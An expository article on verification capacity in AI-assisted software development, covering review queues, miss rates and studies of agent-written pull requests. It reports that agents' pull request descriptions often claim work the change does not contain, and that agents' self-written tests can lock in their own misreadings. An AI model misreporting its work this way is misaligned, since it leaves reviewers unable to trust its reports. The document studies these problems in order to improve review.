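# Verification capacity in AI-assisted software development: the limits on checking code and how to divide review

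## How software changes are checked before release

Software verification means confirming that a program does what its specification requires. Most teams verify one change at a time. A change is a proposed edit to a codebase, the shared source code from which a team builds its product, and can range from one line to several thousand. On the code-hosting site GitHub, developers submit a change as a pull request, which some companies call a diff. A change can't take effect until it passes one or more checks, called review gates.

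For decades, people wrote software changes and other people checked them, both with help from automated tools. From 2025 onward, AI systems began to write whole changes in large numbers, and they write them faster than people can confirm that they are correct. Teams therefore have to ration checking by deciding how much each change gets, when, and from whom. Following one small change through the whole process makes it clearer what can be rationed.

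### One change, from request to release

An online shop's marketing team asks for a 10 percent discount on orders over $100. The request doesn't say whether the $100 includes shipping, whether customers can combine the discount with a coupon, or whether an order of exactly $100 qualifies, so the developer's plan has to settle these questions. Suppose all three answers are no. Together with the request, these answers form the specification, even if nobody writes them down. Reading the plan at this stage can confirm that marketing and the developer mean the same thing by "over $100", but it can't verify the code, which hasn't been written yet.

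The developer then writes the code, perhaps a dozen lines that compare the subtotal with 100 and multiply by 0.9, or has a coding agent write it. *The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026) describes such an agent as a large language model (a system trained on huge amounts of text that can generate prose and code) working in a loop. The agent reads and edits files, runs commands and tests, takes in the results, and tries again until it reaches the goal or a stopping condition. Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two examples.

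Automated checks usually run next. Static analysis examines code without running it and finds errors such as a price stored as text where the program needs a number. Large companies use it heavily. *Modern Code Review* (Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues, 2018), a study of practice at Google, reports 110 analyzers covering more than 30 programming languages. Static analysis won't catch a developer typing 0.09 instead of 0.9, because both are valid numbers.

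A test suite runs the code. It is a collection of small programs, each of which feeds the software an input and compares the output with the answer the test's author expected, such as $80 for an $80 order or $108 for a $120 order. A pass shows that the code gave the expected answers for those inputs. Older tests in the suite also show that the discount has not broken refunds or gift wrapping, to the extent that they cover those features. But if the $80 and $120 tests are the only new ones, the code will pass even if the programmer wrote "at least 100" where the plan meant "more than 100", because neither test uses an order of exactly $100.

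The next step is code review. According to the handbook *Software Engineering at Google*, someone other than the author examines the code, often before it enters the codebase. The reviewer sees the old lines beside the new ones and leaves comments. The author revises the code or replies, and this repeats until the reviewer marks the change "looks good to me". Google asks for three approvals: one that the code does what its author claims and that another engineer can understand it, one from an owner of that part of the codebase, and one that the code follows the conventions of the programming language. One person usually gives all three.

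A careful reviewer of the discount rule might spot the error at exactly $100. She might also notice that the rule covers gift cards, so a customer can repeatedly buy a $200 card for $180 and spend it at face value. No test fails, because nobody thought to test for this. An AI reviewer is a language model that does this kind of reading instead of a person, or before one does. Some AI reviewers see only the changed lines, while others work as agents that search the rest of the codebase and run the code.

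Merging adds the approved change to the shared codebase. Merging doesn't itself check the change, but many teams rerun the tests on the combined code because two changes that work separately can fail together. The change is then released, often in stages. In the checkout example, 1 percent of customers get the new version first while the team watches errors and sales. Some organizations rely on staged release in place of review. It can show how the change behaves with real orders, including combinations no one would have thought to test, but it exposes real customers to any remaining defects. A defect that gets past every check and reaches users is called an escaped defect, and the gift-card hole could easily become one.

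### Checking the code and checking the intent

The discount rule contains two kinds of mistake. At exactly $100 the code departs from the plan, while with the gift cards it follows a plan that is bad. *Verifying and Validating Software Requirements and Design Specifications* (Boehm, 1984) distinguishes the two in terms that software engineers still learn. Verification is the question "am I building the product right?" and validation is the question "am I building the right product?", as quoted in the textbook *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems*.

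Most automated checks address only verification. A test compares the code with somebody's expectation, and if that expectation is wrong, a passing test preserves the error. In *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt*, Storey (2026) separates a software system into its goals and intent, its code, and the team's shared understanding of both. Storey points out that tests can pass while the product behaves incorrectly.

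Code review is usually where someone might notice bad intent, and there is some dispute about whether a machine can do this. *Agentic Code Review* (Osmani, 2026) recommends running AI reviewers on everything because they catch real bugs, but leaving people to decide whether a change was the right one to build. Osmani argues that a model reviews the code in front of it and rarely flags a requirement that nobody wrote down. This claim is based on a practitioner's experience rather than measurement, and it may be too strong. An AI reviewer with access to the shop's past fraud reports could well ask about gift cards, while a human reviewer from another team who has never heard of the fraud could well miss the issue.

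Passing tests do not prove that code is correct, and they are weaker evidence when the same agent wrote both the code and the tests. If an agent misreads a discount for orders "over $100" as including orders of exactly $100, it will probably write a test that expects the discount at $100, and the code will pass. In *Information Needs in Code Review*, Estes, Khanmohammadi and colleagues (2026) say reviewers should see, for each check an agent reports, whether it came from the project's own test suite or from a script the agent wrote, and whether the agent changed it between runs.

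### Counting a reviewer's mistakes

Any reviewer, human or machine, can pass a wrong change (a false acceptance) or reject a correct one (a false alarm). Here are invented counts for a reviewer who judges 1,000 changes, of which 100 are wrong.

| | Rejected | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong changes | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Correct changes | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 170 | 830 | 1,000 |

The false acceptance rate, or miss rate, is the share of wrong changes that the reviewer accepts, here 20 of 100, or 20 percent. Recall is the share of wrong changes that the reviewer catches, the remaining 80 percent. The false alarm rate is the share of correct changes that the reviewer rejects, here 90 of 900, or 10 percent. Precision is the share of rejected changes that are wrong, here 80 of 170, or about 47 percent.

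The reviewer's precision is only 47 percent largely because most of the changes she checks are correct. If only 20 of 1,000 changes were wrong, then with the same error rates she would reject 16 wrong changes and 98 correct ones, and her precision would fall to 14 percent. The mix also affects how many defects get through. In the table, 20 of the 830 passed changes are wrong, about 2.4 percent. If 300 of the 1,000 had been wrong, she would have passed 690 changes, and 60 of those, nearly 9 percent, would have been wrong. A team whose reviewers are as good as before can therefore ship more defects because more of the changes they receive are wrong.

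None of these numbers means much alone, because a reviewer could get perfect recall by rejecting every change or avoid all false alarms by passing every change. Published figures often cover only missed defects or only false alarms, and they often count individual comments, whereas the table counts whole changes. For example, the AI company Anthropic reports, in a figure cited by Osmani, that its engineers marked under 1 percent of its review tool's findings as incorrect. That is very high precision by those engineers' judgment, but the figure doesn't measure how many defects the tool missed.

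The two errors also have different consequences. A false acceptance may let a defect into the release. A false alarm wastes somebody's time, and people who see too many stop reading the findings. Sadowski and colleagues describe how developers at Google can click "Not useful" on an automated finding, and the company fixes or disables analyzers that collect too many of these clicks.

### What review is for besides finding defects

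Many programmers review code mainly to find defects, but most review comments are about other things. In *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*, Bacchelli and Bird surveyed 873 programmers at Microsoft, and 44 percent ranked finding defects as their top reason for reviewing. Bacchelli and Bird also classified 570 comments from real reviews. Only 14 percent concerned defects, mostly small logic errors, while 29 percent proposed improvements such as making code more readable or removing unused lines. Similarly, only two of 44 Google engineers surveyed about a change they had just put through review said that the comments had found a bug.

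These counts probably understate how well review filters out defects. One comment about gift cards could matter more than a year of comments on variable names. Authors also take more care when they know a colleague will read their code, as Google's handbook observes, and this effect doesn't show up in the comments. Still, most of what reviewers write is plainly about things other than defects.

Much of that discussion is about understanding the change. At Microsoft, questions and answers about what a change does and why were the second most frequent category, and developers named understanding as the hardest part of review. The early Google employee who introduced review there told Sadowski and colleagues that its main aim was to make developers write code that other developers could understand, and that it also meant more than one person knew each piece. Storey describes a student team that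 lacked such knowledge. The team was building a product at speed and got stuck in week eight, when simple changes kept breaking things in unexpected places. None of the students could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts were supposed to fit together, which was a deeper problem than the messy code they blamed.

Review also keeps a design consistent. If the shop already has a module for promotions, a reviewer who knows this can stop a developer from adding a second one, even if the new code works. Review also makes people accountable for changes. *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (Treude and Baltes, 2026) lists accountability among five roles that a pull request combines, since it records who proposed a change and who approved it. The other four are integrating the code, reviewing it, recording the rationale, and letting outsiders contribute. Two large open-source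 projects, the Linux kernel and the compiler project LLVM, now ask contributors to mark AI-assisted work with an "Assisted-by" tag.

Sources disagree about whether these purposes need code review. Houck (2026), in *What are code reviews even for?*, warns that teams that automate review away will lose the teaching and shared ownership that came with it. Laycock (2026), in *Maybe We Shouldn't Be Reviewing All This Code*, replies that a finished change is a late and awkward place to teach. Laycock recommends designing together and programming in pairs beforehand, and keeping human review for exceptions such as a sensitive security boundary. Monperrus goes furthest, arguing that agents can serve every goal of review more cheaply, including knowledge transfer, because they can write explanations and update documentation at each merge.

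Laycock's point is a good one for teaching and for design. Monperrus's is harder to accept as it stands, since an explanation transfers knowledge only if somebody reads it, and Monperrus concedes that teams will probably lose the informal conversations through which they pass on what they know. Current AI reviewers do little to fill that gap. In a study of 278,790 review conversations that Estes and colleagues cite, more than 95 percent of the agents' comments addressed defects or code improvement. That may reflect how companies set the tools up more than what the models could do. Accountability is the purpose of review that is hardest to shift away from people. Monperrus, too, keeps human approval for high-risk changes, novel architecture, and regulated code where a named person must bear legal responsibility.

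### Why review kept pace with writing, and what agents changed

Review kept pace with coding by what Osmani calls a happy accident, because a senior engineer could read code faster than a junior one could write it. In Google's logs of roughly nine million changes from 2014 to 2016, the median developer wrote about three changes a week and reviewed four. The median change touched 24 lines, usually went to one reviewer, and finished the whole process in under four hours. Reviewing took only about three hours of a developer's week. Every author was also a reviewer, so hiring another person to write code also added someone to check it.

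One developer can now set several agents to work at once but still reads code at the old speed. According to GitHub, agents were opening more than 17 million pull requests a month on its platform by June 2026. Nearly every practitioner account that Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) drew on in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* starts from this gap between writing and reviewing code. They sampled 3,100 blog posts and forum threads about code review and used them to build a theory of causes and effects, which they offer as a set of claims to test.

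Besides speed, practitioners in that sample complain that agents' code looks clean and idiomatic, so reviewers relax and approve it sooner. Reviewers used to be able to treat rough code as a sign of a careless author, but agents' code doesn't give them that sign. The complaint about intent seems more serious. A developer who writes the discount rule by hand learns at least part of how the checkout works, and a reviewer can ask her whether gift cards should count. When an agent writes the rule, the developer may accept it without learning any of this. The reviewer then has to work out the reasons for the change before judging it, and may have no one to ask.

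Osmani regards this as a tooling problem, because agents reason about alternatives as they work but the tools usually discard that reasoning. Osmani proposes having the agent attach a log of what it tried to do and what it ruled out. However, an agent's account of its own work can be wrong. In a study of 23,247 agent-written pull requests that Estes and colleagues cite, the most common mismatch between description and code was a description that claimed work the change did not contain. Estes and colleagues propose extracting a short summary from the recorded session, which includes all files read, commands run and edits abandoned, and linking each item in the summary to the step it came from. They have not yet tested whether reviewers approve fewer wrong changes when given such a summary. They rate even a complete record as only a partial answer to the question of rationale. The record contains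 the agent's stated reason for each edit, but marketing would have to confirm whether the shop ever wanted to discount gift cards.

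## What verification capacity is and how review queues form

Verification capacity is the number of changes per unit of time that a team can check at a stated miss rate. Suppose the online shop has one full-time reviewer. She needs a tenth of a working day, about 48 minutes, to read a change properly, and even then she misses 20 percent of the changes that are wrong. Her verification capacity is ten changes a day at a 20 percent miss rate. The number of changes means little without the miss rate, because any reviewer can get through more changes by reading less of each.

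Strictly, the figure should also include a false alarm rate, because otherwise a reviewer who rejected every change unread would have almost unlimited capacity. It also applies only to a particular mix of changes, since ten discount rules take less work to review than ten database migrations.

*Flow-by-Flow* (2026), which covers AI output in fields where errors have serious consequences, expresses the same limit as an inequality, V × L ≤ C. V is the number of outputs that need review in a period, L is the reviewer time each one needs at the required depth, and C is the reviewer time available. Verification capacity is C divided by L, provided that review at that depth achieves the stated miss rate.

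### A reviewer who doubles her output by skimming

Under pressure, the shop's reviewer starts to skim. She now spends 0.05 day on each change, which doubles her review throughput, the number of changes she processes in a day, from 10 to 20. Suppose that one change in ten is wrong and that skimming raises her miss rate from 20 to 50 percent (an invented figure, since the effect of speed on accuracy has to be measured). She used to see one wrong change a day and miss 0.2 on average. Now she sees two and misses one on average, so five times as many defects get past her.

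Her verification capacity at a 20 percent miss rate is still ten changes a day. At a 50 percent miss rate it is still 20, because she could always have skimmed. To raise capacity, the team has to get more changes checked at the same miss rate, for instance by making changes easier to read or hiring a second reviewer.

The team might even think review has improved, because the reviewer now catches one wrong change a day, up from 0.8. *Flow-by-Flow* points out that organizations respond to the errors they observe, while undetected errors also rise with volume.

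*Beyond Code Generation* (Bhati, 2026) proposes counting only "production-qualified changes", those that have passed every gate required for their type. This is better than counting pull requests, but the skimming reviewer would double that count too, since her approval is one of the gates. The paper also warns that low verification costs can come from rubber-stamping, and recommends reducing them at a fixed reliability target, which serves the same purpose as fixing the miss rate.

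Test coverage measures how much of the code a test suite runs, not whether the code is correct. The shop's $80 and $120 tests run every line of the discount rule but miss the error at exactly $100.

Verification debt is the amount of work waiting to be verified, and verification capacity is the rate at which it can be verified. According to notes by Chiang (2025) in *Think in Context*, Amazon's chief technology officer, Werner Vogels, used the term "verification debt" in a 2025 keynote for what happens when AI generates code faster than people can understand it. The debt accumulates when output exceeds verification capacity. *Agentic Agile-V* (2026), a proposed process for engineering with agents, instead describes it as accumulating when output grows faster than capacity. That is slightly off, because a reviewer who can check ten changes a day won't fall behind when arrivals double from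 two to four a day.

*Managing Verification Debt* (2026) argues that in scientific research, an untested idea can stay untested without harm as long as everyone treats it as provisional, and that the debt begins when somebody builds on it. By the same reasoning, a pull request waiting for review isn't yet debt. It becomes debt when the team merges it unchecked and other code starts to depend on it. A team that receives more changes than it can verify will therefore have a growing queue if it holds every change for review, or growing debt if it merges them unchecked.

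### Why waits rise before the reviewer is full

A queue can form even when the reviewer has time to spare. The standard queueing model has one reviewer who takes changes in order of arrival. Changes arrive at random at an average rate λ, and each needs a review time S, which may vary. Utilization, written ρ, is the share of her time that the reviewer is busy. It equals λE[S], where E[S] is the mean review time, or equivalently the arrival rate divided by capacity. For the shop, eight changes a day against a capacity of ten give ρ = 0.8. If ρ reaches 1, the queue grows without limit. Below 1, the Pollaczek–Khinchine formula gives the mean wait before a review starts:

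Wq = λE[S²] / (2(1 − ρ))

E[S²] is the mean of the squared review times, so long reviews weigh heavily in it. The lecture notes *The M/G/1 system* derive the formula in a few steps. A new change waits for the reviewer to finish any review in progress and then to review every change already in line. She is busy with probability ρ, and a review in progress has E[S²]/(2E[S]) left to run on average. By Little's law, the average number of changes in line is the arrival rate times the mean wait, or λWq. Reviewing them takes λWq × E[S] on average, which is ρWq. So Wq = ρWq + ρE[S²]/(2E[S]), and solving for Wq gives the formula.

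If eight changes arrive each day and each takes exactly 0.1 day to review, the average wait is 8 × 0.01 / (2 × 0.2) = 0.2 day, or about an hour and a half.

Now suppose the team adopts an AI assistant that shortens most reviews. Ninety percent take 0.04 day, but 10 percent take 0.54 day because the reviewer has to work through code that looked fine at first. The mean review time falls by 10 percent, to 0.09 day, and utilization falls to 0.72. But the mean squared review time triples, from 0.01 to 0.0306, so the wait for a review more than doubles, to 8 × 0.0306 / (2 × 0.28), or about 0.44 day.

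The long reviews are a tenth of the total but take up 60 percent of the reviewer's busy time. When a change arrives while she is busy, she is therefore usually in the middle of a long review, with an average of 0.27 day still to go. Harchol-Balter and Scully write in *The most common queueing theory questions asked by computer systems practitioners* that short jobs end up "inheriting" the delays of long ones.

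The formula gives these waits as arrivals increase:

| Changes a day | Utilization, every review 0.1 day | Wait in days | Utilization, mixed reviews | Wait in days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 0.05 | 45% | 0.14 |
| 8 | 80% | 0.20 | 72% | 0.44 |
| 9 | 90% | 0.45 | 81% | 0.72 |
| 9.5 | 95% | 0.95 | 86% | 1.00 |
| 9.9 | 99% | 4.95 | 89% | 1.39 |

Waits rise steeply near full utilization because the reviewer can work off a backlog only in the time left after reviewing new changes. When eight changes arrive a day, she has time for two more, so a backlog of four takes about two days to clear. When 9.5 arrive, she has time for only half a change more, so the same backlog takes about eight days, and another burst is likely in that time. In the last row, the mixed reviews give the shorter wait because, close to the limit, a shorter average review time matters more than the variability.

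### Rework from escaped errors

Bartolucci and Vivo (2026) apply this formula in *Queue & AI* to tasks that people can either do by hand or give to an AI and then review. A task done by hand takes τH hours on average. An AI-assisted task takes r hours of review, plus R hours of rework if an error escapes that review. Its total time is r + MR, where M is 1 if an error escapes and 0 if not. Longer review lowers p(r), the probability that an error escapes, but with diminishing returns, and some errors may survive any amount of review.

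In Bartolucci and Vivo's main example, a task takes one hour by hand, with little variation. With AI help, it takes half an hour of review, but 15 percent of tasks also need rework, which averages about 2.3 hours, so the mean is 0.85 hours. If a task arrives every two hours on average, the wait is about 33 minutes by hand and 42 minutes with AI help. They call this combination of shorter tasks and longer waits the "variance wedge".

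Above about 0.76 tasks an hour, the team using AI has the shorter waits. At 0.9 an hour, the team working by hand is so near capacity that tasks wait about five hours, compared with three with AI. So in this model, AI help lengthens waits for teams with spare capacity and shortens them for teams with little left. The numbers are illustrative, and Bartolucci and Vivo don't fit them to data from any real team.

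Whether AI help can rescue an overloaded team depends only on average times. Total demand has to stay below the team's capacity, and switching a task to AI reduces demand only if

r + p(r)μR < τH

where μR is the mean rework time. The speed at which the AI writes its draft doesn't appear in this condition. With the example's numbers, AI help stops saving human time once more than about 21 percent of tasks need rework. A team that receives 1.1 one-hour tasks per hour is overloaded by hand, and has to switch at least 61 percent of them to AI before the queue stabilizes. At 1.2 tasks per hour even a complete switch isn't enough.

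These calculations assume a fixed arrival rate, which fits coding agents poorly. Cutting the mean time per task from 1 hour to 0.85 lets the team handle about 18 percent more tasks, but agents can easily increase the number of changes by more than that. Bartolucci and Vivo say they do not account for demand that responds to the system. Bhati observes that companies often budget for AI licenses before verification, and compares this to adding machines at the start of a production line without adding inspectors.

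The model also treats rework as an extension of the original task. An escaped defect more often comes back days or weeks later, as a bug report and then a new change that needs its own review. The average load is the same, so the stability condition still holds, but the reviewer has fewer very long jobs. If the rework in the example comes back much later as a separate task, and both waits count, the point at which AI help starts to shorten waits falls from 0.76 to about 0.69 tasks an hour, which shrinks the wedge but doesn't eliminate it.

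If a team hands off work with a defect, and another team fixes it or customers put up with it, the first team's records will show human time saved that the organization as a whole may not have saved. Bartolucci and Vivo therefore recommend following tasks after handoff and recording whether they return as work.

### How well real review fits the model

Most teams have several reviewers, and they are far from interchangeable. *Factoring Expertise, Workload, and Turnover into Code Review Recommendation* (2023) reports that the top 20 percent of reviewers did 80 percent of the reviews in the projects studied. *Improving Code Reviewer Recommendation* (Rigby, Rogers and colleagues, 2023) describes a test at Meta of a tool that recommended less busy reviewers to about 28,000 code authors. They accepted the suggestion when that reviewer had reasonable expertise, and otherwise went down the list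 to someone more experienced. If only one person on a team of ten can judge payment code, the team can review only as much payment code as that person can. Bartolucci and Vivo define capacity as the attention of the scarce reviewing layer, not as headcount.

In theory, it is better to share a queue where possible. Harchol-Balter and Scully show that delays drop sharply when several servers draw from one line, because the servers are rarely all busy at once. But a shared queue evidently helps only if somebody picks up the next item. When an author at Meta asked a whole team to review a code change, no one in particular was responsible for it. Rigby and colleagues ran a randomized trial with 12,500 authors in which the tool assigned such changes to one of the top three recommended reviewers. Time in review fell by 11.6 percent, and they found no sign that reviewers rushed.

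**Random arrivals.** In the model, changes arrive randomly and independently of one another. If the shop's eight changes came at even intervals, the reviewer would finish each 0.1-day review before the next change arrived, and none would wait. Bunched arrivals lengthen the wait. If a developer's four agents finish together, so that changes arrive in batches of four, twice a day on average, the batch formula in *The M/G/1 system* gives a mean wait of 0.95 day instead of 0.2, even though the reviewer is exactly as busy as before.

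The model also assumes that arrivals don't depend on the queue. In a closed system, a new job arrives only after an old one finishes, and Harchol-Balter and Scully report that delays there are much smaller and much less sensitive to variable job sizes. A developer who waits for one review before starting the next change works roughly this way, unlike an agent that opens a new pull request while its last three are still waiting.

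The order of review also affects the wait. If the reviewer in the mixed example always took short reviews before long ones, without interrupting a review in progress, the mean wait would fall from 0.44 to about 0.22 days. But she would have to know in advance which reviews were short, and a subtle error often shows up only when she reads the code.

Reviewers may not work at a steady pace. In *Load Effect on Service Times*, Delasay, Ingolfsson and colleagues (2018) collected studies of how service times respond to load and found no single pattern. Toll payments got faster in heavy traffic because drivers in line had time to get their change ready. Hospital workers sped up as load rose but slowed down after long periods of overwork. The evidence on code reviewers is thinner. Rigby and colleagues cite a study of the browser engine WebKit in which reviews took longer when reviewers had longer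 queues.

In a second version of their model, Bartolucci and Vivo drop the steady pace. The reviewer now weighs the harm from an escaped error against the delay her reading causes for the drafts waiting behind it. She leaves a draft unread if its estimated risk of error is below a threshold, which rises with congestion. In one example, a shift toward riskier drafts raises the threshold from about 11 to 33 percent. She also stops reading any riskier draft once its remaining risk has fallen to the threshold, so even the drafts she checks now leave with a 33 percent chance of error. She keeps the queue under control by accepting a higher miss rate.

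Hurrying can also lengthen the queue. Chan, Yom-Tov and Escobar (2014), in *When to Use Speedup*, model a service, such as an intensive care unit, where staff hurry once it gets crowded and hurried customers are more likely to return. If a fraction p of visits leads to another, each customer needs 1/(1 − p) visits on average. Hurrying helps if it shortens visits by a larger factor than it increases their number, and can then stabilize a queue that would otherwise grow forever. Otherwise it adds load, and the service can have two self-sustaining states, one calm and one rushed. A burst of arrivals can push it from the calm state into the rushed one. In one simulation, this happened after about 220 days with no change in the settings.

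The shop's reviewer is probably in less danger of this than the theory might suggest. Skimming saves her 0.05 day per change and raises the share of changes in which she misses a defect from 2 to 5 percent. Her workload would rise only if each extra missed defect later took up more than about 1.7 days of her time. Below that, skimming shortens the queue, and the harm falls mostly on others. For example, a customer who finds the gift-card hole can cost the shop a lot of money, but the reviewer spends no time on it until somebody sends her the fix.

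## Whether review now limits software delivery

A queue like the shop's can form at any company, but that doesn't show that review holds back software delivery in general. That claim assumes that the volume of changes has outgrown what reviewers can get through, that changes now wait longer, and that faster review would increase the amount of working software released. The first two assumptions can be true without the third. If every change at the shop waits an extra day for review but is eventually released, customers get each feature a day late, and the shop releases as many features a year as before.

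### The volume of changes

Rojas (2026), in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*, reports that agents started over 40 percent of GitHub pull requests in September 2026, up from 17 percent in March. Many of those probably belong to one-person projects with no reviewer to overload, so figures from inside companies are a better test of the first premise.

*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that changes merged by people at Meta grew by 105.9 percent in a year, measured in significant lines of code. Changes per developer rose by 51 percent, and agents accounted for more than 80 percent of that rise. If both figures describe the same changes, each developer now sends about three times as many lines to review. Over the same period, the share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell, and some large groups had thousands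 of changes waiting. Adams, Banga and their colleagues all work at Meta, and they use these figures to explain why the company needed the automated review system they built. Growth figures for one company can also vary a lot with what people count. *220 Per Cent More Code* (SmarterArticles, 2026) recounts a Reuters investigation that found code changes to Meta's internal platforms had risen by 220 percent.

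In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company asked engineers to double, within a year, the number of pull requests they merged per person. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracked 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at the company from January 2024 to April 2026, comparing each developer's output before and after they started using AI. Output rose by about 12 percent when a developer first adopted the tools and kept rising with use. The company came close to its target in the tenth month.

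The load on each reviewer doubled too, yet changes kept merging. Automated reviewers soon covered more changes than people did, and people increasingly approved changes without comment. The rates of reverts (undoing a merged change) and of fixes after merging stayed flat. Review throughput therefore roughly doubled. It is harder to say whether verification capacity also doubled, since the revert rate is a crude substitute for the rate at which review misses defects. He et al. regard the company as an unusually favorable site, with unlimited access to AI tools. Its engineers also knew they had to increase the number of merged pull requests.

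Spotify had a similar experience. According to InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026), the rise in merged changes led the company to rework its testing, monitoring and rollback. A merged change has already passed whatever review the company requires. So the first premise holds up well as a claim about careful human reading, but rather badly as a claim that review gates can't let more changes through.

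### How long changes wait

The best evidence on waiting comes from *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, by the Harvard economists Chen and Stratton (2026). It uses data from Jellyfish, which sells software for monitoring engineering teams. According to Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, the paper's November revision follows 720,542 engineers at 655 firms between January 2021 and August 2026 and draws on 445 million events in their work. The events include GitHub activity, tasks in the tracking system Jira, and calendar meetings. The data also show when each firm adopted which AI tools.

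Chen and Stratton use staggered difference-in-differences, which is possible because firms adopted coding agents at different times. They take the change at firms that adopt agents and subtract the change over the same months at firms whose adoption status stayed the same. If pull requests rise by 40 percent in the first group and 5 percent in the second, the estimated effect of agents is roughly 35 percentage points. This works only if the two groups would otherwise have changed by similar amounts. Chen and Stratton argue that they would have, because legal approval, security checks and pilots take much longer at some firms than at others, for reasons that plausibly have little to do with growth. Their argument is reasonable, but a firm that buys agents may also reorganize its teams in the same quarter, and the method can't separate the two effects.

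After adoption, pull requests rise by 35.7 percent, and the time from submission to approval rises by 56.1 percent. Changes wait 59.9 percent longer for a reviewer to start, and the review itself takes 58.5 percent longer. The total rises by less than either part, presumably because Chen and Stratton estimate the three effects separately. By Little's law, a firm with these average effects would have about 2.1 times as many changes in review at any moment (1.357 × 1.561).

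Comments per change also rise, by 38.6 percent, and Woodruff concludes that the typical firm responds "by reading harder". But Chen and Stratton estimate that review labor rose by 43.4 percent while lines of code rose by 44 percent, which suggests that reviewers put about as much work into each line as before. If so, changes probably spend much of the extra review time waiting between rounds of comments. In the August version of their paper, Chen and Stratton also found that a larger share of changes needed revision, which would add rounds.

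The slowdown may be recent. In a post about a preliminary version of the study, Jellyfish said its own data showed pull requests moving through faster. That version covered about 100,000 engineers at 500 companies. Firms were then still getting used to AI assistants, which suggest code as a developer types and produce far less of it than agents do.

Jellyfish checked the August manuscript for proprietary information but not for its scientific content, and a Stripe fellowship, a Harvard program and Schmidt Sciences funded the research. The sample is the bigger weakness because, as Woodruff notes, firms that pay for engineering analytics are presumably more disciplined than most.

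Survey answers support the same conclusion, though less clearly. Kerner (2026), in *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders say the AI agents*, describes a LeadDev survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe. Of these, 38 percent said review had slowed since they adopted AI tools, and 25 percent said it had sped up. Forty-five percent named code review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in software delivery.

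CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey, and people who agree to answer questions about code review probably find it more pressing than those who don't. Developers can also badly misjudge their own speed. In a trial by the research organization METR, recounted in *93 of developers use ai coding tools. productivity hasnt moved*, developers took 19 percent longer with AI but believed they had been 20 percent faster. Even if the survey's answers are accurate, most respondents did not name review capacity.

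Agarwal and colleagues found that agents' pull requests in public GitHub projects merge several times faster than people's. One reason may be that 40.1 percent of them were examined only by the developer who invoked the agent, while 21.5 percent of human pull requests were examined by nobody besides their author. Agarwal and colleagues warn that the comparison depends on how researchers classify the developer who invoked the agent. Agents' changes receive independent review more often than people's if that developer counts as a reviewer, but less often if the developer counts as the author. These findings are compatible with Chen and Stratton's, because agents' changes could merge faster than people's while both wait longer than they did in 2024.

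### From code to finished software

The relevant outcome for the third premise is finished work, which Chen and Stratton measure by counting resolved Jira issues, or tasks whose code has reached production. In the November revision, these rose by 13.7 percent after firms adopted agents, little more than a third of the rise in pull requests, and the result is statistically borderline. In the August version, which used data to March 2026, they found no significant rise and ruled out one above 12 percent. Adding a few more months of data and somewhat changing the set of firms moved the estimate above that limit. Agents may have improved over the summer, or the estimate may not be very stable.

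In August, Chen and Stratton tested whether firms now take on bigger tasks, which would mean that a small rise in the number of tasks hides a large rise in output. They predicted how long each task would take an engineer and found no change in the average. Bug reports per developer also didn't change significantly in the November data, although Woodruff points out that counting bug reports is very different from counting outages.

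Longer waits alone can't explain the gap. A change approved in three days instead of two still reaches production, so after a short lag, completed tasks should rise as much as pull requests. Review lowers output only if the backlog keeps growing, if authors abandon changes, or if reviewing takes engineers' time from other work. Chen and Stratton's estimates fit the last possibility, since coding labor fell by 22.7 percent as review labor rose. But firms also opened about a fifth more pull requests per finished task than before (1.357 / 1.137). If the extra ones mostly repair agents' mistakes, better code would raise output more than faster review would.

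Chen and Stratton also simulate the next five years. If review continues at its current pace, output rises by 57.8 percent by 2031 and then levels off. If review speeds up as fast as coding, output rises by 341.4 percent. These figures quantify the third premise, but they come from a model in which review can be the bottleneck, and no firm in the data has tried the second scenario.

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), which Eastwood describes in the MIT Sloan article *AI boosts worker productivity*, is another large study with a similar pattern. It followed more than 100,000 GitHub developers who adopted autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, or agents that work alone. Many people who appear not to use AI today use it privately, so the study matched each developer with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. The table gives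 estimated output after adopting all three kinds of tool, as a multiple of output without them.

| Stage | Multiple |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files touched | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of edits) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

The last row needs some care because agents that work alone can't release software. Eastwood notes that Demirer and colleagues therefore did not calculate these agents' effect on releases. Agents that work alongside the developer give a fairer comparison, and the pattern remains for them, with lines of code up 741 percent, pull requests up 65 percent and releases up 20 percent.

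The steepest fall in the table, from 17.3 to 3.9, comes before anyone has opened a pull request, so review can't have caused it. Review happens between pull requests and releases, along with merging, testing, and deciding that a version is ready. Release counts also don't measure how much each release contains. A project that keeps publishing one version a month but puts twice as many improvements in each has shipped twice as much with the same release count.

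Demirer and colleagues sum up the fall-off as an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces and the human effort at the next stage. The elasticity measures how easily one can stand in for the other. At zero they combine in fixed proportions, like bicycle frames and wheels, and 0.25 is not far from that. With equal weights, which are only for illustration, the standard formula gives output as

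Y = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

where A is the AI's production and H is effective human effort, both set to 1 at the start. Doubling A raises output by 21 percent, and even unlimited A raises it by only 26 percent. Doubling A and also making people 20 percent more productive raises output by 42 percent. On this model, relieving the human stage clearly pays, but H covers all the human work at that stage, and the estimate doesn't separate review from the rest.

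The study leaves out internal company software and measures quality only indirectly, through ratings and downloads. The University of Pennsylvania's Mack Institute and the Chicago AI Incubator funded it. It also relies partly on internal data from Microsoft, which owns GitHub and sells Copilot, and Demirer and two coauthors disclose that two of the three are paid research consultants for Microsoft. DX's *Five studies that are changing how I think about AI* also raises the question of whether the fall-off reflects a lasting limit or organizations that have not yet adapted.

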